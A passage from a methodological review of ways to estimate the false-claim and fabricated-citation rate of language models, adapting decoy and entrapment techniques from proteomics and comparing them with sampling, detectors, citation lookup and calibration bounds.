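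*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in the journal *Cureus*. The journal retracted the peer-reviewed paper after the hoax became known. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the citation had made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real.

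It isn't clear how the chatbots first got information about the condition. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data collected from the web, but a few months is a short time for new text to reach a trained model, so some of the chatbots may have found the posts through a live search.

Bixonimania would no longer work as a decoy. A model that described it in 2023 would have been fabricating, whereas one that repeated the preprints in 2024 was only mistaken, because it had a source. A current model might accurately describe it as a hoax, and a careless grader could still count that reply as an acceptance.

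A model's own fabrications can also enter the literature. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in open-access biomedical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. This could bias design C if models repeatedly invent the same references. A verifier with web search might find an invented reference in a published paper and accept it, but find no trace of a newly written decoy. The estimate would then be too low, though nobody appears to have tested this.

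### Safeguards

Fresh decoys for each study would reduce the risk of leaks. A researcher could publish the recipe in advance and the decoys only after the count, so that others can check the work. The researcher also needs to search again for each decoy's invented name just before use, in case it has appeared somewhere. The decoys can't stay completely secret if the researcher tests a commercial model, because the company that runs it receives them. Fresh decoys also don't help if a model has learned to recognise decoys made with the recipe.

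Gupta and colleagues concluded that decoys might be reliable only with search tools that work in a single stage and score a match using only the spectrum and the peptide. For scientific claims, this would mean a verifier that is given only one claim and its source at a time. That rules out the equivalents of T+ and the two-pass search, but an LLM verifier's score also depends on what it learned in training, which the researcher can't inspect. To find out whether the verifier treats decoys and false claims alike, a researcher would have to hide other known false claims among the real ones and count how many it accepts.

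## Checking the estimate with hidden false claims

Proteomics researchers already test search software this way, using a method called entrapment. They take sequences that can't be in the sample, add them unlabelled to the target database, and run the software as usual. The software uses its own decoys to report a list at an FDR of, say, 1%, and the researchers then count the hidden sequences on that list. The software has to treat these unlabelled sequences like real candidates, so they can expose a threshold that is too lenient.

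Feng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps*, tested five search engines by searching spectra from a heat-loving microbe against a database of its 2,045 proteins and 20,187 human ones. Most results roughly matched the 1% error rate estimated from the decoys. But human proteins made up 3.2% of the protein list from the engine Tide and 2.7% of the list from X!Tandem.

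### From hidden entries to an error rate

The errors on a list include both hidden entries and false matches to the original targets. Nobody can recognise the false matches, so researchers have to estimate their number from the hidden entries. Wen and colleagues found that earlier studies made this estimate in several incompatible ways, and worked out what each one can show.

Let *T* be the number of original targets on the list, *H* the number of hidden entries on it, and *r* the ratio of hidden entries to original targets in the database. In the table's invented example, the software accepts 950 targets and 10 hidden entries, and *r* is 1.

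| Estimate | Formula | Example | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | *H*(1 + 1/*r*) / (*T* + *H*) | 2.1% | An upper bound, on average |
| Without the 1/*r* term | *H* / (*T* + *H*) | 1.0% | A lower bound |
| Sample | (*H*/*r*) / *T* | 1.1% | Neither |

The combined estimate assumes a version of equal chance, in which false matches are at least as likely to land on hidden entries as on original targets. With *r* at 1, ten hidden entries then imply at most about ten false targets, so at most about 20 of the 960 entries are false. This is the doubled formula of Elias and Gygi, with hidden entries in place of decoys. If *r* were 5, ten hidden entries would imply only two false targets.

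Without the 1/*r* term, the formula counts only the errors the researcher can see. The true proportion can't be lower than the result, provided the hidden entries really are false.

The sample estimate looks like *D*/*T*, the usual formula for decoys, but it describes only 950 of the 960 entries it should cover. The software's reported rate covers all 960 because the software can remove its own decoys but not the hidden entries. The sample estimate is usually too low and occasionally too high, so it can't show that a tool works or that it fails.

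The combined estimate is often much too high. If a target peptide really is in the sample, accepting it is no error, but the software may still accept a hidden entry by mistake, and the formula then adds a false target that doesn't exist. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a tighter upper bound. They shuffle each target's sequence to make a hidden partner for it, and calculate

paired estimate = (*H* + *H*₁ + 2*H*₂) / (*T* + *H*)

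*H*₁ is the number of accepted hidden entries whose partner scored below the threshold. *H*₂ is the number whose partner also reached the threshold but scored lower than the entry.

The last two terms estimate the number of false targets. A false target should be as likely to pass alone as its hidden partner, so *H*₁, the number of hidden entries that passed alone, estimates how many false targets did the same. When a false target and its partner both pass, each is equally likely to score higher, so doubling *H*₂ gives the number of such pairs. A hidden entry that scores below an accepted partner adds nothing to the estimate, because that partner may well be correct.

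In the example, suppose that five of the ten hidden entries passed alone, one outscored its accepted partner and four scored below theirs. The paired estimate is then (10 + 5 + 2)/960, or 1.8%.

### Three verdicts

The researcher compares the bounds with the FDR that the software reported. If the upper bound is below the reported FDR, the test is evidence that the software controls its error rate. If the lower bound is above the reported FDR, the software apparently doesn't control its error rate. If the reported FDR lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive.

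With the invented counts, a tool that reported an FDR of 3% would pass, one that reported 0.5% would fail, and the result for one that reported 1.5% would be inconclusive. A tool that reported 1% would technically fail because the lower bound is 1.04%, but with one fewer hidden entry the bound would be 0.94%. The bounds describe the FDP of a single list, whereas the tool controls the average FDP, so Wen and colleagues recommend using large datasets or averaging over several hidden sets. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive result counts tentatively against the tool.

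In *ProjDIA*, Yuliantoro and Li (2026) tested a program that identifies peptides in human samples by hiding bacterial and yeast peptides among the human candidates, 1.63 for every human one. At a reported FDR of 1%, the program accepted 2,712 human peptides and 23 hidden ones. The lower bound is 0.84% and the combined estimate is 1.36%, so the result is inconclusive because the reported 1% lies between them. With the sample formula, the estimate would have been 0.52%, and the program would have appeared to pass comfortably.

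That mistake is common. Of the 17 earlier studies that Wen and colleagues surveyed, eight used the sample estimate. Six used the lower bound, which can't show that an error rate is low enough. Two of those were still acceptable because they had hidden at least five times as many sequences as there were targets, which brings the two bounds within 20% of each other. Only one study used the combined estimate, so, counting those two, three of the 17 were valid.

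Practice has begun to change since then. *Carafe2 enables high quality in silico spectral library generation* reports both a paired upper bound and a lower bound. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, a public test module still in alpha, follows the same approach.

### Results in proteomics

To test the estimates, Wen and colleagues used spectra from a laboratory mixture of 18 known proteins. They searched the spectra with Tide, using a procedure that should control the FDR, and averaged the results over 100 sets of decoys and hidden entries. The paired estimate stayed very close to the reported FDR, while the combined estimate was always above it and the other two were below it.

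The researchers then added castor bean peptides to the target database, 636 for every peptide from the 18 proteins. Any castor bean match was false, and a match to one of the 18 proteins was almost certainly correct, so they could count the errors directly. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with this count, but the sample estimate was much too low.

Next came software in everyday use. On ordinary human-cell data, the paired estimates for four established programs were close to the reported FDR. In a newer mode, data-independent acquisition, the instrument doesn't select single peptides but breaks up everything within a range of masses at once, so each spectrum is a mixture of several peptides. Wen and colleagues tested three popular programs for such data on up to ten datasets, at a reported FDR of 1%:

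| Program | What it lists | Controlled | Inconclusive | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | Peptides, by charge | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | Proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut | Peptides, by charge | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

None of the three consistently controlled its FDR. The evidence is mostly inconclusive for peptides, with bounds such as 0.7% and 1.3%, but clear for proteins, where EncyclopeDIA's lists had lower bounds of 3.2% to 6.7%.

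The worst peptide results came from single cells, which contain very little protein. The bounds were 2.3% and 4.7% for DIA-NN, and 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. DIA-NN's peptide list for these data was up to 48.3% longer than it would have been at a paired estimate of 1%. On datasets where the estimate was between 1% and 2%, the list was at most 6.7% longer.

Hiding more sequences made the results worse. With eight hidden entries per target, the lower bound on the error rate for DIA-NN's proteins was almost 7%. Wen and colleagues caution that the error rate may not be that high in an ordinary search, where the database isn't mostly false.

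In *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied entrapment to OmniNovo, the model most similar to an LLM here because it generates peptide sequences directly from spectra. At a reported FDR of 1%, OmniNovo's estimated FDP was 0.019% with one hidden sequence per match and 0.03% with a hundred. With the same increase in hidden sequences, the estimate for MaxQuant, a database search program, rose from 1.49% to 29.22%.

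OmniNovo's figures may be too optimistic. A sequence the model writes is already its highest-scoring answer for the spectrum, so a shuffled copy will rarely outscore it, even when the original sequence is wrong. Hidden false claims written to test an LLM could be too weak for the same reason.

### Hiding false claims in a pipeline

Entrapment tests a reported error rate, so it requires a system that reports one, as a few systems for AI-generated hypotheses do. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds patterns in a model's behaviour and provably keeps the FDR within a limit under certain conditions. In its experiments, LLM-based methods without such control had FDRs of 40% to 95%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) builds FDR control into the software that runs AI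 research agents, and warns that an implementation can silently violate the assumptions behind the mathematics. Hidden false hypotheses would test the finished system rather than the proof.

For scientific claims, entrapment could test a pipeline that uses design C, in which each claim competes with its own decoy. No one appears to have run such a test, but one with 1,000 claims could work as follows.

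1. Collect 1,000 false claims, one on the same subject as each real claim.
2. Mix them into the list before the pipeline writes its decoys, so that each hidden claim gets a decoy of its own.
3. Run the pipeline without changes and record the FDR it reports.
4. Identify the hidden claims on the final list, and calculate the lower bound and the paired estimate.
5. Run the pipeline again without the hidden claims to produce the list that readers will use.

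The best false claims to hide are errors that the same model has made in the same field, because they have gone through the same selection as the errors on the list. A researcher could collect them by asking the model questions with known answers and keeping the wrong replies. They should include claims wrongly attributed to real papers, to catch a verifier that checks only whether a cited paper exists.

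The safest place to insert a hidden false claim is the list of claims. A researcher could instead add questions about invented subjects and let the model fabricate the answers. The equivalent in proteomics is to search spectra from a distantly related organism. *On the use of tandem mass spectra acquired from samples* (2024) found that the assumptions behind this method are likely to fail in practice, while hidden database entries can be a reasonable choice.

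Planting false papers among the model's sources would test for mistaken claims, not fabricated ones. Anyone running that test should use a private copy of the sources so that the false papers don't spread as the bixonimania preprints did.

Pipelines with several stages need extra care. Suppose the first stage discards whole answers that look unreliable. It may discard a hidden claim placed in its own answer while keeping a false claim that appears in a good answer. Yi and Fu solve the equivalent problem in proteomics by linking each hidden entry to its target, so that the first stage keeps or drops both.

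Someone other than the pipeline's developers should collect the hidden claims, using a different method from the one that produces the decoys, and reveal them only after the list is final. Yuliantoro and Li went further in one of their tests by keeping the hidden peptides, and the decoys made from them, out of the steps that adjust the program to the data. This prevents the program from fitting itself to the hidden entries, but the program then no longer treats them like real candidates. False targets could still enter the training data as supposedly correct examples and gain higher scores, while hidden entries could not. The concern is that this would lower the estimated error rate, whereas the one comparison showed that leaving the hidden entries out did not raise it. For claims, it seems better to put the hidden ones through every step that the real ones go through.

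### Facts known in full

A researcher would also want to test whether the bounds are right for claims, as Wen and colleagues did with the 18 proteins. This requires a subject in which someone can check every possible claim. There is a precedent in the study of gene activity, where *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II* used a sample in which every RNA molecule was known. At a nominal 5%, a standard correction understated the true FDR in four of the five analyses that used it.

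Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, may provide the most suitable material for LLMs. They asked models for claims about two published tables of machine-learning results. One table, NAS-Bench-201, covers small neural networks that differ in six connections, with five options for each. A claim might be that changing one connection to a certain option helps accuracy more when another connection has a certain setting. It counts as true if the difference is at least two percentage points, in the same direction, on all three sets of test images.

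This allows 1,740 possible claims, of which 198 are true. The other table allows 296, of which 41 are true. When Yang and Shi asked Claude Sonnet for ten claims at a time about NAS-Bench-201, 79% of its claims were true and the other 21% were its own errors.

Because the table identifies those errors, a researcher could run the whole pipeline on such claims, with others that the table shows to be false hidden among them, and compare both bounds with the exact error rate. The researcher could also measure *q*, the chance that one of the model's own false claims beats its decoy. The verifier must not have access to the table, or it would look up the answers.

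The list would contain only about 250 different claims even if the model found all 198 true ones at 79% accuracy. That is enough to test a limit of 10% or 20%, but not 1%. Some false claims also miss the two-point mark only narrowly, so a verifier that accepts them is hardly wrong. A pipeline that passes on neural networks may still fail on biology, where the models have learned different errors.

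### When hidden claims and decoys share a flaw

The invented example from the section on π0 shows what the test can detect. In that example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of decoys. The table adds 1,000 hidden claims, paired with the real ones, and keeps the earlier assumptions about the contests. All figures are for the combined list.

| Model's own false claims that the verifier accepts | Hidden claims that it accepts | Reported FDR | Lower bound | Paired estimate | Actual false share |
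|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 15% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 9% | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| 40% | 10% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 19% |

The test works when the hidden claims are as convincing as the model's own errors. It supports the sound pipeline and exposes the one whose decoys are too weak, because that pipeline's lower bound is more than three times its reported FDR.

When the hidden claims are as weak as the decoys, the paired estimate is close to the reported FDR, much as it is for the sound pipeline. The test therefore does not reveal that the pipeline's reported FDR on the ordinary list is 3.0% when the real figure is 9.5%.

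The test also needs many hidden claims. With only 100, the lower bound for the sound pipeline would be 1.3% and the combined estimate 14%. The reported FDR of 4.9% lies between them, so the result would be inconclusive.

Proteomics researchers have argued about the same weakness. Madej and Lam object that it is circular to use shuffled hidden entries to test software that itself uses shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues partly agree, but reply that many faults come from how software uses its decoy labels. Hidden entries have no such labels, so even shuffled ones reveal faults like Percolator's. Likewise, hidden claims generated the same way as the decoys would expose a verifier that has memorised particular decoys, but not one that has learned to recognise their style.

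A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. The lower bound holds as long as the hidden claims are false, even if they don't resemble the model's own errors. But it applies only to the list that includes the hidden claims, so if those claims are much more convincing than the model's own errors, the pipeline may fail the test but still do well on its usual material.

Entrapment can also reveal errors introduced when a pipeline combines results. Feng and colleagues merged the lists from five search engines, each with an FDR of 1%, and found that hidden sequences made up 2.6% of the merged list. The engines tend to agree on correct matches but make different mistakes, so merging accumulates their errors. A pipeline that keeps any claim accepted by at least one of several verifiers would probably have the same problem.

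Using two hidden sets made in different ways can guard against a shared flaw. *Prospective ICH Q2(R2)-Aligned Total-Error Validation of Label-Free Untargeted Proteomics* used one set of shuffled hamster peptides and another of peptides from thale cress and other species, each with about one hidden peptide per target. It also resampled the peptides to show how uncertain each estimate was. For claims, one set could contain the model's own wrong answers and the other real findings attached to the wrong experiment. If the verifier accepts one set much more often than the other, a single acceptance rate can't represent both kinds of error.

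The researcher can also compare the hidden claims with the decoys directly. *Benchmarking Software for DDA-PASEF Immunopeptidomics* set each program's threshold twice, once with its own decoys and once with hidden thale cress sequences. Every program made more identifications at 1% with the hidden sequences, so the programs weren't rejecting their own decoys too easily.

But two sets of false claims can agree and still miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues found little difference between shuffled and foreign sequences in their tests, and note that neither kind represents confusion between closely related peptides. In model output, a similar error would be a number taken from the right experiment but the wrong run. A test will miss such errors unless the hidden claims include some of that kind.

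## Other ways to estimate a fabrication rate

The most direct way to estimate how many of a model's claims are false is to check some of them. In an invented example, experts check 400 claims drawn at random from a long list and find that 48 are false. The estimate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. This method assumes only that the sample is random and that the experts are right. Decoys and hidden claims have a weakness that it avoids, because they rely on artificial falsehoods resembling real ones.

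Experts have to check many more claims when errors are rare. If 1% of claims are false, they would have to check about 1,500 to estimate that share to within half a percentage point, and they would have to repeat the work for each new model or subject. Researchers therefore often use a program, called a detector, to flag false claims, and use expert labels only to measure how accurate the detector is.

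### Correcting a detector

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Its precision, *P*, is the share of flagged claims that really are false. Its recall, *R*, is the share of false claims that it flags. If it flags *H* of *N* claims, about *P* × *H* of the flagged claims are false, and these make up a share *R* of all the false claims on the list. So

estimated false share = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

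In an invented example, a detector with a precision of 64% and a recall of 80% flags 125 of 1,000 claims. About 80 of the flagged claims (64%) are false. These are 80% of all the false claims, so the list contains about 100 false claims, or 10%.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) applied this formula to 11 open models in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, the models answered them, and a detector compared each answer with the article. Averaged over the languages, the models' estimated hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens.

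To measure precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers and deliberately insert errors. For five languages, human annotators also labelled the errors. This cost $4,581, or about $3 per answer, and most of the annotators who passed the screening test dropped out because the work was demanding. The GPT-4 version cost about $77 per language. The rates calculated from the two sets of labels correlated at 0.83, so the researchers relied on GPT-4's labels for the other 25 languages.

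The correction can affect the estimated rate more than the detections do. Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, 16.8% of tokens, and Sindhi the lowest, 5.8%. But the detector's recall was only 33% in Hebrew, so the formula multiplied the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. These multipliers imply that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. Most of the gap between the two languages therefore depends on whether the detector also misses two thirds of natural errors in Hebrew.

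The inserted errors serve as decoys, and recall is one minus the decoy acceptance rate. If natural errors are harder to spot than inserted ones, the real recall is lower than the measured recall and the estimated rates are too low. The human labels don't remove this problem, because the annotators read the same answers with GPT-4's errors in them. Of the errors they marked, they rated only about 40% as likely to fool a reader.

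Precision can bias the estimate in the other direction, because it depends on the share of claims that are false. Suppose the detector in the invented example flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. On a test set in which half the claims are false, its precision is 94%. On the list of 1,000 claims, only 100 of which are false, it flags 80 false claims and 45 true ones, so its precision is 64%. A researcher who used the 94% would estimate a false share of 14.7% instead of 10%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured precision on answers with inserted errors, which probably contained more errors than ordinary answers do, and this may have inflated their estimated rates.

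Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone only has to check a sample of the flagged claims. Recall is harder to measure because the missed errors are scattered among hundreds of unflagged claims. Decoys could help by providing an estimate of recall to use alongside the precision measured on real claims.

### Looking up citations

For some claims, a database can replace the expert. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references to see whether the cited works exist. The references came from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

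1. They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. An LLM removed references to non-academic sources, and the team extracted the remaining titles again. This left 1.54% without a match.
3. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

A reference can fail all three steps and still be real, for instance because its title is garbled or no index covers its journal. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the method's ordinary error rate and count only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

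Like decoys, the old references show how often the method raises a false alarm, because no chatbot could have invented them. The subtraction is right only if the rate of ordinary errors has not changed. The third step may also miss some invented references, because it accepts a title that several papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, so an invented reference that models keep repeating could pass as real.

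These percentages describe finished papers, many of which were written without an LLM. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measured the models' own output. Ten models produced 69,557 citations in four fields, and a program searched for each one in three databases. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking for recent references instead of foundational ones raised the rate by 19 percentage points.

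Naser checked the program with another LLM that could search the web. All 75 of the sampled "confirmed" citations were real, but so were 8 of the 75 sampled citations that the program had classed as hallucinated. The program classed 42% of all the citations as hallucinated. Given a precision of 67/75 and a recall of about 100%, the detector formula corrects this rate to 37%. The true rate is probably lower still, because Naser's headline figures count only confirmed matches as real, and 71 of 75 sampled "probable" matches were real too. Both corrections suggest that Naser's rates are too high, although Naser calls them conservative.

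Looking up a citation is quick (the median was 1.2 seconds in Naser's study), and nobody has to judge a scientific claim. But the lookup shows only whether the cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for a real paper to be cited for something it doesn't contain, which their method can't detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found this to be the most common kind of error among unsupported numbers.

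### Thresholds set with labelled answers

Other methods control which answers reach the reader. *FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes one that makes a model decline to answer when its uncertainty is high.

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Score how certain the model is each time, for example by asking the same question 15 times and measuring how much the answers vary.
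3. Set a threshold that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of wrong answers would pass.
4. For new questions, show only the answers that score above the threshold.

For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the third step needs at least 59 wrong answers. With fewer, the method declines everything. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the scores, but the new questions have to resemble the old ones. Nie and colleagues offer an extension for cases where the new questions differ from the old ones in a known way.

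The 5% is a limit on the share of *wrong* answers that pass. Readers want to know the share of *passed* answers that are wrong, which can be much higher. In one test, the model LLaMA-13B answered 30.8% of the questions in the HotpotQA set correctly. With the limit at 5%, 3.8% of its wrong answers passed, which is within the limit, but only 49.7% of the answers that passed were right.

At the published rates, the model would get about 3,083 of 10,000 questions right and 6,917 wrong. About 261 of the wrong answers would pass, along with about 259 of the right ones, because the threshold rejected most right answers as well as most wrong ones, and there were more than twice as many wrong answers to begin with. On another question set, a different model and certainty score let through 3.3% of wrong answers, and 83.8% of the passed answers were right. The two tests let through nearly the same percentage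 of wrong answers, but the false shares among passed answers were about 50% and 16%. The mixture formula for design B explains the difference, since the false share also depends on π0 and on how many answers pass.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, limit the opposite mistake, flagging a question that the model answers correctly. They collect 1,000 questions that the model reliably gets right, usually meaning that at least 18 of 20 sampled answers match the reference. For a new question, they calculate a conformal p-value, which uses the earlier formula for several decoys per claim but counts how many of those 1,000 questions look at least as suspicious, instead of how many decoys score at least as high. They do this for each of several measures of uncertainty, and combine the p-values with a stricter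 version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In their tests, when the method wrongly flagged 10% of the questions the model answered correctly, it caught 72% to 90% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. As with FactTest, these rates alone don't determine what share of the answers that pass are false.

Decoys could replace the wrong answers in FactTest, which would remove the need for labelling. The guarantee would then cover decoys, and would extend to the model's own errors only if those errors scored no higher than the decoys.

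### Facts that appear once in the training data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use the training data to derive the minimum rate mentioned earlier, without looking at any model output. Their argument starts with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule that uses the share of facts appearing only once in a sample to estimate how often the next fact will be new. If many facts appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others.

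Because a calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies, it must give unseen statements about as much probability as new facts really have. But for arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true. Far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In its simplest form, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

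false share ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. In an invented example, a model is trained on a million posts, half of which contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and its miscalibration is 10 percentage points. If possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, at least about 39% of the model's statements of this kind should be false.

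This bound can be calculated without labeling any of the model's claims. But besides the earlier assumptions about prompts and unseen statements, it assumes that the training data contains no errors. Calculating it also requires counting facts in the training data, which companies rarely publish. Further training to make a model more truthful tends to make it less calibrated, which lowers the bound, possibly to zero.

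The bound is also of little use for citations. Kalai and Vempala point out that most papers appear many times in the training data, if only in publication lists and indexes, so their argument gives no reason for a model to invent references. The ten models Naser tested still invented them, often at rates above 40%. Other causes must be involved, such as limited capacity to remember titles, and the lower bound doesn't include them.

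Later work makes it harder to turn the bound into an estimate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that the weights on once-only facts and miscalibration varied considerably with model type, model size and the data. *Innovation* (2026) separates whether a model must produce falsehoods from how often it does. It also notes that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions gives no information once the training data are large enough.

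Scientific claims pose a deeper problem because a claim that appears nowhere in the training data may be a discovery. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen claims that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each claim on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on it should produce one false claim for every discovery. If the chance is 10%, it should produce nine.

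The study tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas for materials, varying the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share went from 0 to 100%, one model's success at naming materials discovered later rose from 21.3% to 27.8%, with 16 attempts at each. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and false proposals both increased. A high share of once-only facts therefore doesn't determine how many of a model's new claims are false. That depends on how plausible the frontier claims are, which the study says is hard to estimate in practice.

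### What each method needs

| Method | What it provides | Truth labels | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | False share of the list | For every sampled claim | The labels are right | Experts' time |
| Corrected detector | False share of the list | Enough to measure precision and recall | Both are the same on the list as in the test | Labels for each model and subject |
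| Citation lookup | Share of cited works that don't exist | None, apart from spot checks | The databases are complete, or their gaps stay constant | A few seconds per citation |
| FactTest | Limit on the share of wrong answers that pass | To identify wrong answers | New questions resemble the labelled ones | Questions with known answers, and repeated sampling |
| Conformal p-values | Limit on the share of right answers flagged | To identify right answers | New questions resemble the labelled ones | About 1,000 correct cases, and repeated sampling |
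| Once-only facts | Minimum false share | None for the output | The model is calibrated, and unseen claims are equally likely to be true | Access to the training data |
| Decoys in competition | False share of the winning claims | None for the count | False claims win half of their contests | Realistic decoys |

The decoy count requires no labels, but a researcher needs some to show that the count is meaningful. The researcher can get them by labeling a small random sample of real claims.

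In the earlier list, 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and the verifier accepts 74% of the claims and 10% of the decoys. Suppose an expert checks 200 claims at random and finds that 40 are false. This puts π0 at 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%. If there are enough decoys to measure their acceptance rate precisely, the design B formula then gives a false share of 2.7% among accepted claims, with a range of 2.0% to 3.4%. The expert could also estimate that share without decoys, using only the checked claims that the verifier accepted. There would be about 148 of these, and four would be false. This also gives 2.7%, but with a wider interval of about 1% to 7%.

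The much narrower range obtained with decoys assumes that the verifier accepts real errors as often as decoys, and the sample can barely test this. If the verifier accepted 4 of the 40 false claims, its true acceptance rate for such claims could be from 3% to 24%. At 24%, the false share would be 6.5%, nearly as high as the upper end of the expert's own interval. The sample couldn't distinguish good decoys from mediocre ones, but it would expose very weak ones, since a verifier that accepted 16 of the 40 would almost certainly have a true rate above 20%.

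To measure a 10% acceptance rate to within five percentage points, a researcher needs about 140 real false claims. An expert would have to check about 700 claims to find that many if 20% are false, and about 7,000 if 2% are false. It would be simpler to label the accepted claims and leave out the decoys. Labeling enough claims to test the decoys is worthwhile only if the researcher can reuse the labels, for instance by testing a method for making decoys once and then applying it to many lists from the same model and field.

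A researcher could more easily collect hundreds of the model's wrong answers to questions with known answers, the source suggested earlier for hidden claims. The researcher could give them to the verifier along with decoys on the same subjects and compare the two acceptance rates. But these errors would all concern settled questions, and a model may make different mistakes about new findings.
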